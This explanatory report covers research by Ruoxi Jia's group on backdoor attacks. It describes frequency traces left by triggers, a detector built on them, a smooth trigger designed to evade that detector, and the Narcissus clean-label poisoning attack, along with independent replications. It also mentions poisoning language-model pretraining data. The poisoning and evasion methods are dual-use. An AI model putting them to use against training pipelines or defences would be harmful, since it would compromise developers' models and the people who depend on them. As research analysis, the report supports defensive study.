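# Ruoxi Jia's research on backdoor attacks: frequency triggers and Narcissus

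## What is a backdoor planted through training data?

A backdoor attack gives a machine-learning model a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. On other inputs, the model works normally. An attacker can plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means adding manipulated examples to the data on which someone else will train a model, without touching the model itself. Most of the early research concerned image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes such as "bird" or "stop sign". According to 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report, researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic also planted backdoors in language models by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text.

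Ruoxi Jia, an electrical and computer engineer, studies backdoors with a focus on data. She earned her doctorate at Berkeley in 2018 and joined Virginia Tech in 2020, according to *News featuring Ruoxi Jia*, a page from the Sanghani Center, the university's institute for AI and data analytics. Her group also studies privacy and how to measure a dataset's value. In *Enabling Responsible Data Science*, a Virginia Tech faculty profile, Jia says that engineers can draw an explicit boundary around a traditional computer system, but a machine-learning system takes its most important ingredient, data, from outside, which leaves "many potential attack surfaces". The profile gives the example of a self-driving car that reads a stop sign as a speed-limit sign because someone tampered with its training data, and it describes the group's work on training algorithms that withstand such tampering. Jia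 also gave a 2023 *Invited Talk* at a workshop on backdoors in deep learning at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

This report covers two papers from Jia's group. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) found that most known triggers leave traces in an image's frequencies. Yi Zeng and Jia, at Virginia Tech, wrote it with Won Park and Z. Morley Mao at the University of Michigan. *NARCISSUS* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) reported that 25 correctly labelled images among 50,000 can be enough to plant a backdoor. Zeng and Jia wrote it with Minzhou Pan, Hoang Anh Just, Lingjuan Lyu and Meikang Qiu, and it appeared at the security conference CCS in 2023.

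### How a classifier learns a second rule

To build a classifier, a developer collects pictures x₁, x₂, … and attaches a label y to each. The classifier f is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, written θ. For each picture, the training program computes a loss L, which is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. Training searches for the parameters with the smallest total loss:

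θ* = argmin Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep neural network, so the program takes the pictures in small batches and, after each batch, shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The procedure doesn't distinguish a beak from any other arrangement of pixels, so using any pattern that reliably accompanies the label "bird" will lower the loss.

Suppose a developer collects 50,000 pictures in ten classes from many contributors. One contributor submits photographs of trucks, dogs and ships, each with a small white square in the corner and the label "bird". The model gets these pictures wrong at first because everything in them except the square points to another class. Pictures with a high loss change the parameters most, and the easiest way to reduce the loss is to link the square directly to "bird". This link doesn't raise the loss on ordinary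 pictures, since they have no square. After training, the model judges a picture by its content unless a white square is present, in which case it answers "bird". UC San Diego's *Lecture9 data poisoning* attributes this to the same cause as "short-cut" learning, in which neural networks come to rely on any easy cue that fits the labels.

The second rule can be traced to specific parts of the network. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the attack in *BadNets*. They found that some first-layer filters in a backdoored classifier of handwritten digits responded specifically to the trigger. They found no such filters in a traffic-sign classifier, but three groups of neurons in one of its late layers became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

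### Wrong labels and correct labels

The contributor in the example carried out a dirty-label attack, in which the poisoned pictures have visibly wrong labels. Anyone who looks at a truck labelled "bird" will notice the error, and a developer can find some of these pictures without looking through the whole dataset. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) hid 100 mislabelled pictures among 50,000, trained a simple classifier on 1,024 clean ones, and used it to rank the whole set by loss. The 300 pictures with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones.

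In a clean-label attack, every poisoned picture looks correctly labelled to a person, though the white square may still be visible. The simplest version would put the square only on pictures of real birds. This mostly fails because the model can recognise those pictures by their beaks, wings and feathers, which it learns from thousands of other birds. The loss on the poisoned pictures soon becomes small, so training has almost no error left to reduce by linking the square to the label "bird".

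When the attacker later shows the model a truck with a white square, the square also has to outweigh all the visual evidence for "truck". Mislabelled trucks with squares train the model on this conflict, but correctly labelled birds with squares do not. The model may therefore learn an association between the square and "bird" that is too weak to make it classify the truck as a bird.

Keeping the labels correct can make an attack much weaker. Turner and colleagues put a trigger on 1,250 images, a quarter of one class, and kept their labels correct. They repeated this for each of ten classes, and the attack worked more than half the time for only one of them. In the Narcissus experiments, Zeng and colleagues added the BadNets trigger to 25 training images. The attack sent 88.12% of triggered test images to the attacker's class when those 25 images had wrong labels, but only 2.60% when the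 labels were correct.

### Measures and image sets

Those last percentages are attack success rates. If t is the target class, the one to which the attacker wants triggered inputs to go, and T(x) is picture x with the trigger added, then

attack success rate = P( f(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t )

The condition y ≠ t excludes pictures that already belong to the target class. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) omits this condition and counts all test pictures. With ten equally large classes and birds as the target, its formula would give an attack a success rate of nearly 10% against a model with no backdoor, because the model correctly labels pictures of birds. Some attacks work only on one source class, such as trucks. Their success rates cover only that class, so they are hard to compare with rates for attacks that work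 on any picture.

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test pictures, without the trigger, that the model classifies correctly. A large drop in it would reveal the backdoor. For clean-label attacks, Narcissus also reports accuracy on the target class alone, because all the poison is in that class and the overall figure can hide the damage. With ten equal classes, a loss of 20 points on birds lowers overall accuracy by only two points. When Turner and colleagues poisoned every picture in a class, the model relied entirely on the trigger and misclassified ordinary members of the class.

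The poison ratio is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of examples in the whole training set. Some authors divide by the number in the target class instead, which makes the ratio ten times larger when there are ten equal classes. For example, 25 poisoned bird pictures are 0.05% of a training set of 50,000 pictures, but 0.5% of the 5,000 bird pictures in it. For defences, the detection rate is the share of triggered or poisoned images that a detector flags. It means little without the share of clean images that the detector flags by mistake.

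Both of the group's papers rely on standard image sets:

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures of animals and vehicles, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of 5,000.
- GTSRB consists of photographs of German traffic signs, about 35,000 of them for training.
- PubFig contains the faces of public figures; the Narcissus version has 83 people and 12,454 training pictures, at 224 by 224 pixels.
- Tiny-ImageNet has 100,000 training pictures in 200 classes, at 64 by 64 pixels.

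### What attackers could do by 2021

Gu and colleagues had started with an attacker much stronger than someone who contributes pictures. In their scenario, the attacker is a company that a customer pays to train a model, so it sees all the data and can change the training procedure at will. For traffic signs, they used a trigger the size of a sticky note. When the trigger was a yellow square, the model classified 90.3% of stop signs carrying it as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained model. They then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow note stuck on it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. On handwritten digits, the attack succeeded when 10% of the training images were poisoned. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*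 (2021) reports a success rate above 99% at that ratio.

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gave the attacker much less power. The attacker knows neither the model nor the training data and can only add a few pictures. One trigger, tested on face recognition, was a cartoon image blended faintly into the whole photograph, so that each pixel became a weighted average of face and cartoon. The added pictures showed other people but were labeled with the target's name. With 115 of them among roughly 600,000 pictures, or 0.02%, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. That small ratio makes the attack look somewhat more impressive than it was, because the data covered 1,283 people with about 470 pictures each on average, so 115 more were a large addition to a single class.

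Clean-label backdoors came next, and each method had its own way to keep the model from relying on real features instead of the trigger. Turner and colleagues' Label-Consistent attack made the real features harder to use. They altered each bird picture slightly, so that a person still saw a bird but a classifier struggled, and then added the trigger. In training records, the loss on the altered pictures fell when the trigger was present and stayed high when the researchers removed it, so the model was classifying those pictures by the trigger. In the basic version, 75 images gave a success rate above 50% for half of the classes. With a fainter trigger and a more realistic training procedure, the attack needed at least 300 images, which is 6% of the class and 0.6% of the training set. The attacker in the main experiments knows the victim's type of model and has data like the victim's, including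 pictures from other classes. A weaker attacker, with a different dataset and type of model, did less well but still beat the plain clean-label attack.

In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) kept the trigger out of the training data. In the running example, they would imperceptibly change a picture of a bird until a neural network's internal description of it resembled that of a truck with a white square. The victim trains on what looks like a bird, and the square doesn't appear until the attacker uses it. In one test, the attack cut accuracy on unseen pictures from 98% to 40%, but the conditions favored the attacker. The victim adapted an existing model, which the attacker also had, instead of training one from scratch. The model had to tell only two classes apart, and the attacker added 100 poisoned pictures to 800 clean ones in the target class.

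*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) introduced an attack that works even when the victim trains the model from scratch. The method compares how training on the poisoned birds would change the model's parameters with how training it to call a truck with a square a bird would change them. It then adjusts the bird images until both changes point in nearly the same direction, so that training on harmless-looking birds moves the model towards the backdoor. The attacker cannot see the victim's model, so computing these changes requires a surrogate model to stand in for it. Souri and colleagues trained theirs on the victim's training data. On CIFAR-10, the attack had a success rate of 85.27% with 500 poisoned images (1% of the training set) and 24.71% with 50. Both figures cover a single source class.

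The Narcissus paper describes the poison ratios in earlier work as mostly between 5% and 20%. Ratios that high were common. Zeng and colleagues call 10% a standard rate in their frequency paper, and *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021), a paper on defences, tested one attack with 5% of the training samples mislabelled and a clean-label attack with the trigger on 80% of the target class. But attacks could work with far less poisoned data. Chen and colleagues succeeded with 0.02% in 2017, and when Turner and colleagues repeated the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, 75 mislabelled images, or 0.15%, were enough.

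Access to data was the harder limit for the clean-label attacks to overcome. All three methods used pictures from classes other than the target, either to make birds look less like birds or to imitate a truck with a square. Narcissus gives the example of a person who contributes photographs to a face-recognition dataset. That person controls only their own pictures and may not know who else is in the set.

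## Do triggers leave a trace in an image's frequencies?

In their frequency paper, Zeng and colleagues found that triggers, even ones nobody can see, leave a common trace in the fine-grained variation of an image. They used this trace to build a detector, then designed a trigger without it.

### From pixels to frequencies

An image file holds a value for every pixel. The discrete cosine transform describes the same image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad waves that change once across the picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. Each wave has a coefficient, a number that gives its strength. JPEG compression relies on this transform. For one colour channel with N rows and M columns, the coefficients are

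D(u, v) = w(u) w(v) Σ g(r, c) cos[π(r + ½)u / N] cos[π(c + ½)v / M]

Here g(r, c) is the value of the pixel in row r and column c, and the sum runs over all pixels. u and v set how quickly the wave changes down and across the picture, and w is a fixed scaling factor. When u and v are both 0, the cosines equal 1 and the coefficient measures average brightness. In a 32-by-32-pixel picture, u = 1 gives a wave that goes from light to dark once, while u = 31 gives one that changes sign from each row to the next.

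Colours in a photograph mostly change gradually, and sharp edges take up few of its pixels, so the broad waves carry most of the energy. On average, a wave's energy falls with its frequency f roughly as 1/f², so a wave twice as fine carries about a quarter as much.

Zeng and colleagues averaged the frequency coefficients of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 PubFig images, first clean and then with triggers. They examined eight triggers, including the BadNets square, a blended cartoon, two nearly invisible perturbations, and fake facial features from a GAN, a neural network that generates images. All eight added high-frequency artifacts. They found the same result on images of German and Chinese traffic signs.

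### Why triggers add high frequencies

A pasted patch adds high frequencies because it is small and has hard edges. For a black picture with a single white pixel, the sum in the formula has only one nonzero term, a product of two cosines, which is on average about as large for fine waves as for broad ones. A patch of several pixels is less extreme, but its edges still contribute to many frequencies. Because the transform is linear, the coefficients of a patched picture are those of the patch plus those of the rest of the picture. A photograph has little strength at high frequencies to mask what the patch adds.

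Triggers that cover the whole picture leave frequency traces for other reasons. A watermark is unrelated to the pixels around it, so neighbouring values differ more than they would in a photograph. One of the invisible perturbations is fine-grained noise. GAN-made features carry traces of upsampling, in which the network enlarges a small array of numbers into a full picture.

The hard outlines of the cartoon used in the Blend attack probably cause most of the high-frequency artifacts in its blended images. Zeng and colleagues argue that mixing two unrelated images makes neighbouring pixels vary more, but this explanation seems incomplete. Because the transform is linear, a blended image's coefficients are the weighted average of the two originals' coefficients. Blending two smooth photographs therefore cannot create strong high frequencies that neither had.

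### A detector trained on imitations

The detector is a classifier that uses an image's frequency coefficients to classify it as clean or triggered. Zeng and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of clean images and images altered at random with five kinds of change: a white rectangle, a coloured rectangle, random noise, a shadow, and a faint overlay of another picture. The training set contained none of the triggers used in the test. A developer can run such a detector on training data or on the inputs to a finished model. It does not use labels, so a poisoned image with a correct label is no harder to detect.

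The frequency-based detector caught an average of 98.5% of triggered images across seven triggers on CIFAR-10, seven on GTSRB and six on PubFig. Its lowest rate was 90.50%, for BadNets on CIFAR-10, where a comparison detector that used pixels instead of frequencies caught only 1.38%. On PubFig, the pixel detector caught between 68% and 92% of triggered images, but its accuracy was only 50% to 62% because it also flagged about two thirds of the clean ones.

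A simple linear classifier was enough to detect triggers in the large PubFig pictures, since a larger picture has more high-frequency coefficients in which a trigger can show up. On CIFAR-10, whose images are smaller, a linear classifier caught only 28.41% of BadNets images, and Zeng and colleagues needed a network with six convolutional layers.

Jia and her coauthors describe the detector as having no prior knowledge of the attack. This is a slight overstatement, because they chose alterations that follow the attackers' general methods. The white rectangles resemble BadNets squares, and the overlays resemble Blend. They also compared eight network designs on six of the tested triggers before choosing one that handled them all. The next largest design caught only 77.33% of BadNets images.

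### How many clean images does it flag?

The paper gives accuracy and detection rates but no false-alarm rates. These follow from the other two figures, because half of the test images were clean and half triggered. The calculation here is this reference's own:

accuracy = ½ × detection rate + ½ × (1 − false-alarm rate)

For several CIFAR-10 triggers, the detector's accuracy was 98.85% and its detection rate was 99.99%, so its false-alarm rate was 1 + 0.9999 − 2 × 0.9885, or about 2.3%. Suppose a training set of 50,000 images contains 25 poisoned ones. The detector would flag about 1,100 of the 49,975 clean images. Even if it caught all 25 poisoned images, only about one in 47 flagged images would be poisoned.

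A developer could discard everything flagged and lose little data. But the alarms would provide almost no evidence that someone has poisoned the dataset, because a clean dataset would produce nearly as many. On GTSRB, the same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of about 12%.

False alarms rose sharply when Zeng and colleagues trained the detector on CIFAR-10 and used it on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. It still caught at least 96% of the images with each trigger, but its accuracy fell to about 68%, which implies that it flagged more than 60% of clean images. They then tuned it on 100 clean GTSRB images and 100 altered copies. Accuracy rose to about 90% or more for six of the seven triggers. For the seventh, Blend, accuracy was 64.49%, and the detection rate dropped from 96.18% to 45.67%. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the large difference between the two datasets. But when they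 tuned the same detector for Chinese traffic signs, it caught 92.01% of Blend images.

### A trigger without high frequencies

An attacker who knows about such a detector can try to avoid high frequencies. The obvious way is to pass an existing pattern through a low-pass filter, which keeps the broad waves and removes the fine ones. Zeng and colleagues found that the filtered patterns made weak triggers, so they stated the search for a smooth trigger as an optimisation problem with two levels:

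choose δ to minimise Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δ; θₚ), t) + λ Ω(δ)

where θₚ = argmin Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) + Σⱼ L(f(xⱼ + δ; θ), t)

In the first line, the attacker chooses the trigger δ. The first term is small when the victim's trained model assigns triggered pictures to the target class t. The second term, Ω, measures the trigger's roughness, and λ sets its weight. The second line is the victim's ordinary training, with the poisoned pictures xⱼ + δ added under the label t. The two lines depend on each other because every change to the trigger changes the model that training would produce. Solving the problem exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so Zeng and colleagues approximated a solution.

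With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned, the smooth trigger had an attack success rate of 97.25%. Clean accuracy was 84.54%, against 85.50% for a model without a backdoor. Five patterns made by simple filtering averaged 75.54% success, and clean accuracy fell to 76.29%. The model also learned the smooth trigger unusually fast. After one pass through the data, the attack worked about 95% of the time, while the model still got most of its training images wrong.

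The experiment used a 10% poison ratio, or 5,000 images, and the paper reports no smaller ratio for the smooth trigger, so the experiment does not show that fewer poisoned images would be enough. The trigger is also not necessarily hard to see. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) describes the design as "smooth but visible".

The original detector caught only 55.31% of images with a smooth trigger on GTSRB, so Zeng and colleagues retrained their detectors. Adding simply filtered patterns to the training data did not work well, because the CIFAR-10 detector learned only the pattern it had seen and missed others. When they used the smooth trigger instead, the detector also caught 89.37% of images with filtered patterns it had not seen. Rejecting the images it flagged cut the smooth trigger's success on CIFAR-10 from 97.25% to 19.72%, but the defender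 had the attacker's own trigger to train on.

They also tested Meta Neural Analysis, a defence that detects whether a whole model has a backdoor. Its AUC is the chance that it ranks a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. For smooth triggers, the AUC was 0.0776, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. It rose to 0.694 after they added smooth triggers to the defence's training.

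### How the detector did in other researchers' tests

*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) compares the frequency detector with other defences against 11 attacks. Each attack used about the lowest poison ratio at which it still worked well. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, the detector flagged 0.8% of images, fewer than the 2.3% that the original figures imply. On GTSRB, it flagged 34.4%. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results. The last column is the attack success rate after the researchers removed the flagged images and trained a new model on the rest.

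| Attack | Poisoned images caught | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | 100% | 0.7% |
| Label-Consistent (patches, correct labels) | 100% | 1.5% |
| Blend (faint overlay) | 90.7% | 33.7% |
| Adap-Patch (designed to evade other defences) | 65.3% | 98.5% |
| SIG (wave pattern, correct labels) | 41.0% | 67.3% |
| WaNet (slight warping of the picture) | 6.1% | 86.3% |

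The detector did best on patches, as its design would suggest. It did badly on the wave pattern and the warping, neither of which adds hard edges to the picture. A high detection rate can also mislead, because an attack's success depends on how many poisoned images are left and how few it needs. With nine tenths of the poisoned images gone, the Blend attack still worked a third of the time.

*BaDExpert* (2023) reports a test of the detector that Zeng and colleagues released, applied to inputs to finished models. Over 12 attacks, the detector cut the average success rate from 97.2% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy fell by three points. WaNet still succeeded 86.5% of the time and SIG 43.5%. The detector's average AUC was only 73.1%, but the researchers had added noise to the pictures for that measurement. This probably made clean pictures look suspicious, because the detector had learned to flag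 random noise.

Zeng told the Sanghani Center (2021) that attackers who know how an empirical defence works can easily get around it. A later attack, *3S-Attack* (Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2025), supports this. The researchers trained a detector of the same kind on known triggers. It caught at least 98% of images from four older attacks, but only 4% to 6% of WaNet images and about 1% of images from their own attack, which changes few frequencies. On GTSRB, the detector flagged 1.46% of 3S-Attack images and 1.46% of clean ones, so it could not distinguish them. However, Activation Clustering, which looks for two separate groups in a model's internal responses to one class, exposed the attack on both datasets they tested.

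### Frequency triggers and defences since 2021

Other researchers put triggers directly into the frequencies. Wang, Yao and colleagues presented one such attack, FTrojan, in *An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* at ECCV, a computer-vision conference, in 2022. FTrojan makes small changes to middle and high frequencies, mainly in the colour information, to which people are less sensitive. Each change spreads thinly over the whole picture, so defences that look for a small suspicious area don't find one. With 5% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded 98.78% of the time on average over five datasets, and clean accuracy fell by 0.56 points. STRIP, a defence that overlays other pictures on an input and checks whether the prediction changes, missed 98% of triggered traffic signs.

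A longer version of the paper, *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (2021), also tests defences that work on frequencies. Three standard outlier detectors ranked the images by how unusual their frequencies were. Poisoned images made up 5% of the whole set and 5% to 6% of the top-ranked images, so the ranking was hardly better than chance. Unlike the detector of Zeng and colleagues, these methods had no examples of altered images to learn from, so the result doesn't show that their detector would fail too. Smoothing the images weakened the attack but also made the model much less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the mildest Gaussian filter reduced attack success to 26.38% and clean accuracy from 87.12% to 69.72%.

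The same version reports that FTrojan worked less well at low frequencies, with success rates on CIFAR-10 between 14% and 84%. A backdoor can still work without the higher frequencies, and the smooth trigger was an earlier example. Rao, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Rethinking CNN's Generalization to Backdoor Attack from Frequency Domain*, report a low-frequency attack that succeeded 100% of the time on several models and datasets. They argue that convolutional networks, the usual type of image classifier, learn a backdoor by memorising how the trigger changes the distribution of frequencies. On that account, high-frequency artifacts are common because of how people make triggers, and the network can learn other changes just as well. Zeng (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Data-Centric Vulnerabilities in Modern AI Systems*, a dissertation that Jia supervised, also concludes that a successful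 backdoor does not need a high-frequency signature.

Defenders still use frequencies, sometimes in training. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) uses them in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. The method finds the frequency band in which triggered images differ most from clean ones, then adds noise to that band in training images to imitate unknown triggers. This resembles the random alterations of 2021 and has a similar weakness. The published comparison used a block of pixels as the trigger to find the band, and a smooth trigger would differ most from clean images in a different band.

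*Checkerboard* (2026) tests the simplest frequency defence, which deletes an image's high-frequency coefficients and rebuilds it from the rest. This suppressed a fine checkerboard trigger, but a coarser checkerboard largely restored the attack. The paper concludes that such defences rely on the attacker's choice of frequency and do not fix the underlying vulnerability.

Most of this evidence still comes from image classifiers. *FreqDoor* (2026) extends frequency triggers to vision-language models, which take pictures as input and produce text, and describes their use against these models as insufficiently studied.

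## How can 25 correctly labelled images be enough?

Earlier clean-label attacks used triggers unrelated to the target class, such as a white square. In Narcissus, the attacker instead computes a pattern that a neural network already treats as typical of that class. The attacker needs far less information than in the earlier attacks, and the poisoned pictures still look correctly labelled.

### What the attacker knows

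Zeng and colleagues consider a developer who trains a classifier on pictures from many suppliers, one of whom is the attacker. The attacker has some examples of the target class and knows the general task, such as face recognition. The attacker doesn't know which other people will be in the dataset, has none of the training pictures from other classes, and cannot see the developer's model.

The attacker can also collect public pictures of other things, such as strangers' faces from the web. The experiments used Tiny-ImageNet pictures for the attack on CIFAR-10, celebrity faces from CelebA for the attack on PubFig, and object photographs from Caltech-256 for the attack on Tiny-ImageNet. Zeng and colleagues state that the public pictures share no classes with the training set, but for CIFAR-10 the separation may be weaker than this suggests. Tiny-ImageNet has a bullfrog class and CIFAR-10 has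 a frog class, so unless they removed such classes, the attacker had pictures much like some of the victim's.

### The objective

The attacker looks for the pattern that most increases a model's confidence that pictures of the target class belong to it:

δ* = argmin Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δ; θₛ), t), with δ in Δ

Here the pictures xᵢ are the attacker's examples of the target class t, say birds. The attacker adds a single pattern, δ, to all of them. The surrogate model is f with parameters θₛ, which stay fixed during the search. The loss L is small when the surrogate gives "bird" a high probability, so the best pattern, δ*, is the one that most raises that probability across the pictures. Δ is the set of permitted patterns. In the main experiments, a pattern could change each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, which keeps it faint.

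The victim's own model would be ideal, but the attacker cannot see it and uses a surrogate instead. The surrogate learns general visual features from the public pictures and then trains briefly on the target class. This second step raised the attack's best success rate on CIFAR-10 from 85.88% to 97.36%.

This problem is simpler than the search for the smooth trigger, where every change to the trigger also changed the model that training would produce. Narcissus calculates the pattern without accounting for how the poisoned pictures will affect training. The attacker then adds the pattern to a few pictures of birds, keeps the label "bird" and submits them.

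A white square on real birds mostly fails because training has almost no error left to reduce. A pattern that makes the birds more convincing should leave even less error, but Zeng and colleagues expect it to succeed because it is aligned with the target class from the start. On their account, the model needs only a little training to accept the pattern as evidence for "bird", while it has to learn an arbitrary square from nothing.

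### Why the pattern should work on other models

Attackers can also fool an unpoisoned classifier by changing a picture of a truck just enough to move it across the boundary between "truck" and "bird". Where that boundary lies depends on the model and on the other classes in its training data, and the Narcissus attacker knows neither.

The Narcissus pattern pushes bird pictures further into the region that the model classifies as birds. Zeng and colleagues argue that the direction of this push depends mainly on where the bird pictures lie and much less on the boundaries around them. The attacker has bird pictures, so a surrogate model can find roughly the right direction even without training on the victim's truck pictures.

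They tested this on CIFAR-10 with three network designs, using each as both surrogate and victim. The lowest of the nine success rates was 82.05%, and seven were above 97%. Matching designs gave no clear advantage. A pattern from a ResNet-18 surrogate succeeded 97.36% of the time against another ResNet-18, but more than 99% against the other two designs. The results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the tests measured only whether the pattern transfers, not why. All three designs are also convolutional networks, so they may learn similar features.

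### Success rates on three datasets

Zeng and colleagues compared Narcissus with five other clean-label attacks and with the original wrong-label versions of BadNets and Blend. The target classes were birds in CIFAR-10, the singer Miley Cyrus in PubFig, and bullfrogs in Tiny-ImageNet. The table shows attack success rates averaged over three runs.

| Attack | Labels | CIFAR-10, 25 of 50,000 images | PubFig, 3 of 12,454 | Tiny-ImageNet, 50 of 100,000 |
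|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | correct | 97.36% | 99.89% | 85.81% |
| Label-Consistent | correct | 3.21% | 0.15% | 1.72% |
| BadNets | correct | 2.60% | 0.00% | 0.23% |
| Blend | correct | 1.40% | 1.55% | 0.52% |
| Hidden Trigger (one source class) | correct | 4.87% | 0.00% | 2.51% |
| Sleeper Agent (one source class) | correct | 6.00% | 0.00% | 4.00% |
| BadNets | wrong | 88.12% | 0.00% | 0.39% |
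| Blend | wrong | 77.99% | 30.17% | 0.47% |

Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent work on only one source class at a time, so Zeng and colleagues scored them on that class alone. They scored the other attacks on test images from every class except the target. Label-Consistent, Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent also had data from all classes, which the Narcissus attacker did not. But the comparison used far fewer poisoned images than these attacks were built for. Sleeper Agent, for example, had reached its high success rate on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images.

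Narcissus hardly changed accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned model scored 95.20%, against 95.59% for a model trained without poison. Accuracy dropped by 0.36 percentage points on PubFig and 0.17 on Tiny-ImageNet. Accuracy on the target class fell by 1.25 points on PubFig and did not fall on the other two datasets.

The other clean-label attacks could also reach high success rates, but only by damaging the target class. When Zeng and colleagues poisoned 70% of the bird pictures, BadNets, Blend and Label-Consistent all exceeded 90% success. Accuracy on clean bird pictures fell from 94% to about 85%, while every other class stayed above 89%, so a developer who compared the classes would notice the drop.

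The poisoned share of the target class varied more between experiments than the poison ratio, which is measured against the whole training set. The 25 poisoned birds are 0.5% of their class. PubFig has about 150 pictures per person on average, so three pictures are about 2% of a typical class. Tiny-ImageNet has 500 pictures per class, so the 50 poisoned bullfrogs are 10% of their class, although they are only 0.05% of the training set.

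Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons why three pictures were enough on PubFig. Faces vary less than the images in the other datasets, which makes it easier to find a pattern that indicates one class and conflicts with the rest. The pictures are also larger, so the attacker has more pixels to work with.

All these figures come from the April 2022 version of the paper. The abstract of the 2023 conference version by Zeng and colleagues gives matching poison ratios for CIFAR-10, less than 0.5% of the class and 0.05% of the training set. A copy of the lab's code description on Good First Issue, *reds-lab/Narcissus*, still gives three images and 99.89% for the face dataset.

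### What was new

Narcissus's main advance on CIFAR-10 is that it works with correct labels and without any pictures from the other classes, rather than that it needs only 25 images. A plain BadNets patch reached 88.12% from the same number of images, but with wrong labels. Narcissus did slightly better, and no earlier attack had met both conditions with so little poison.

On the other two datasets, succeeding with so few images is part of the advance. Both wrong-label attacks failed on Tiny-ImageNet, and only Blend had any success on PubFig. Zeng and colleagues do not isolate the reason. One possible reason is that the training procedure randomly rotated pictures on these two datasets but not on CIFAR-10. Random rotation can make a fixed trigger harder to learn.

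The high success rates also depend on a stronger trigger at test time. The attacker multiplies the pattern by three before adding it to a test image, so a pixel value can change by up to 48 instead of 16. Zeng and colleagues justify this by saying that people check test inputs less carefully than training data, since a system such as a self-driving car has to respond immediately. Earlier attacks did this too. Label-Consistent, for instance, limited its trigger to 16 in training and used full strength at test time.

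Zeng and colleagues describe their trigger as smaller than those of the other attacks, but they measure only the largest change to any single pixel. A BadNets patch changes a few pixels completely, while a Narcissus pattern changes the whole picture slightly, so this measure is a poor guide to which one a person would notice first.

They designed a small square version of the trigger for the physical world. They optimised it over random positions, rotations and colour changes so that it would still work when photographed from different angles. This version does not use the threefold increase, because an attacker cannot control the exact pixel values that a camera records. They demonstrate it in a video, and the success rates in the table apply only to digital pictures.

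### What happened in independent tests

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested in *Wicked Oddities* whether it matters which images the attacker poisons. They ran Narcissus on CIFAR-10 with the same number of poisoned images (25) and the same victim model (ResNet-18) as the original experiment. With randomly chosen images, the attack succeeded 56.16% of the time on average over three runs, 41 percentage points below the original figure.

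They then used a pretrained model to find pictures that looked unlike the rest of their class. These are harder for a classifier to learn, and poisoning them raised the success rate to 89.65%. With easy, typical pictures, it was only 13.06%. This fits the earlier account of why clean-label attacks tend to fail, and suggests that Narcissus reduces that problem without removing it.

The lower figure for random images may reflect differences in set-up rather than a failed replication. In their general set-up, Nguyen and colleagues targeted class 0, which is airplanes in CIFAR-10, and trained for 300 passes through the data. Zeng and colleagues targeted birds and trained for 200 passes. On Tiny-ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues got a higher figure with random images (90.40%) than the original paper did (85.81%), but they do not state how many images they poisoned there, so the two figures may not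 be comparable.

The choice of target class can greatly affect the attack's success rate. *PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, reports tests of Narcissus on undefended models with each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the target. In these tests, 1% of the training set, or 500 images, was poisoned. When the pattern could change pixel values by up to 8, the success rate averaged 43.95%, with a standard deviation of 33.6 points across classes, and the highest rate for any class was 93.59%. With a limit of 16, as in the original experiments, the average was 83.63% and the highest was 97.36%.

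So the attack did worse for the average class with 500 poisoned images than it did for birds with 25 in the original paper. Part of the gap may come from the trigger's strength at test time. Bhat and colleagues' general definition of such attacks keeps the trigger within the same limit in training and testing, which suggests that they did not make it three times stronger for testing. But results also varied widely between classes, so a result for birds alone cannot represent the whole dataset.

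The attack also worked on every other network design they tested, but its success varied much more than across the original nine combinations. With 1% poison and the limit of 8, average success ranged from 32.70% on MobileNetV2 to 76.39% on a small network built for very fast training.

### Would the pattern work without any poison?

The pattern makes a surrogate model more likely to classify pictures as birds, so it might have the same effect on a victim model trained without any poisoned pictures. The threat would then come from the pattern itself, and the 25 images would matter much less.

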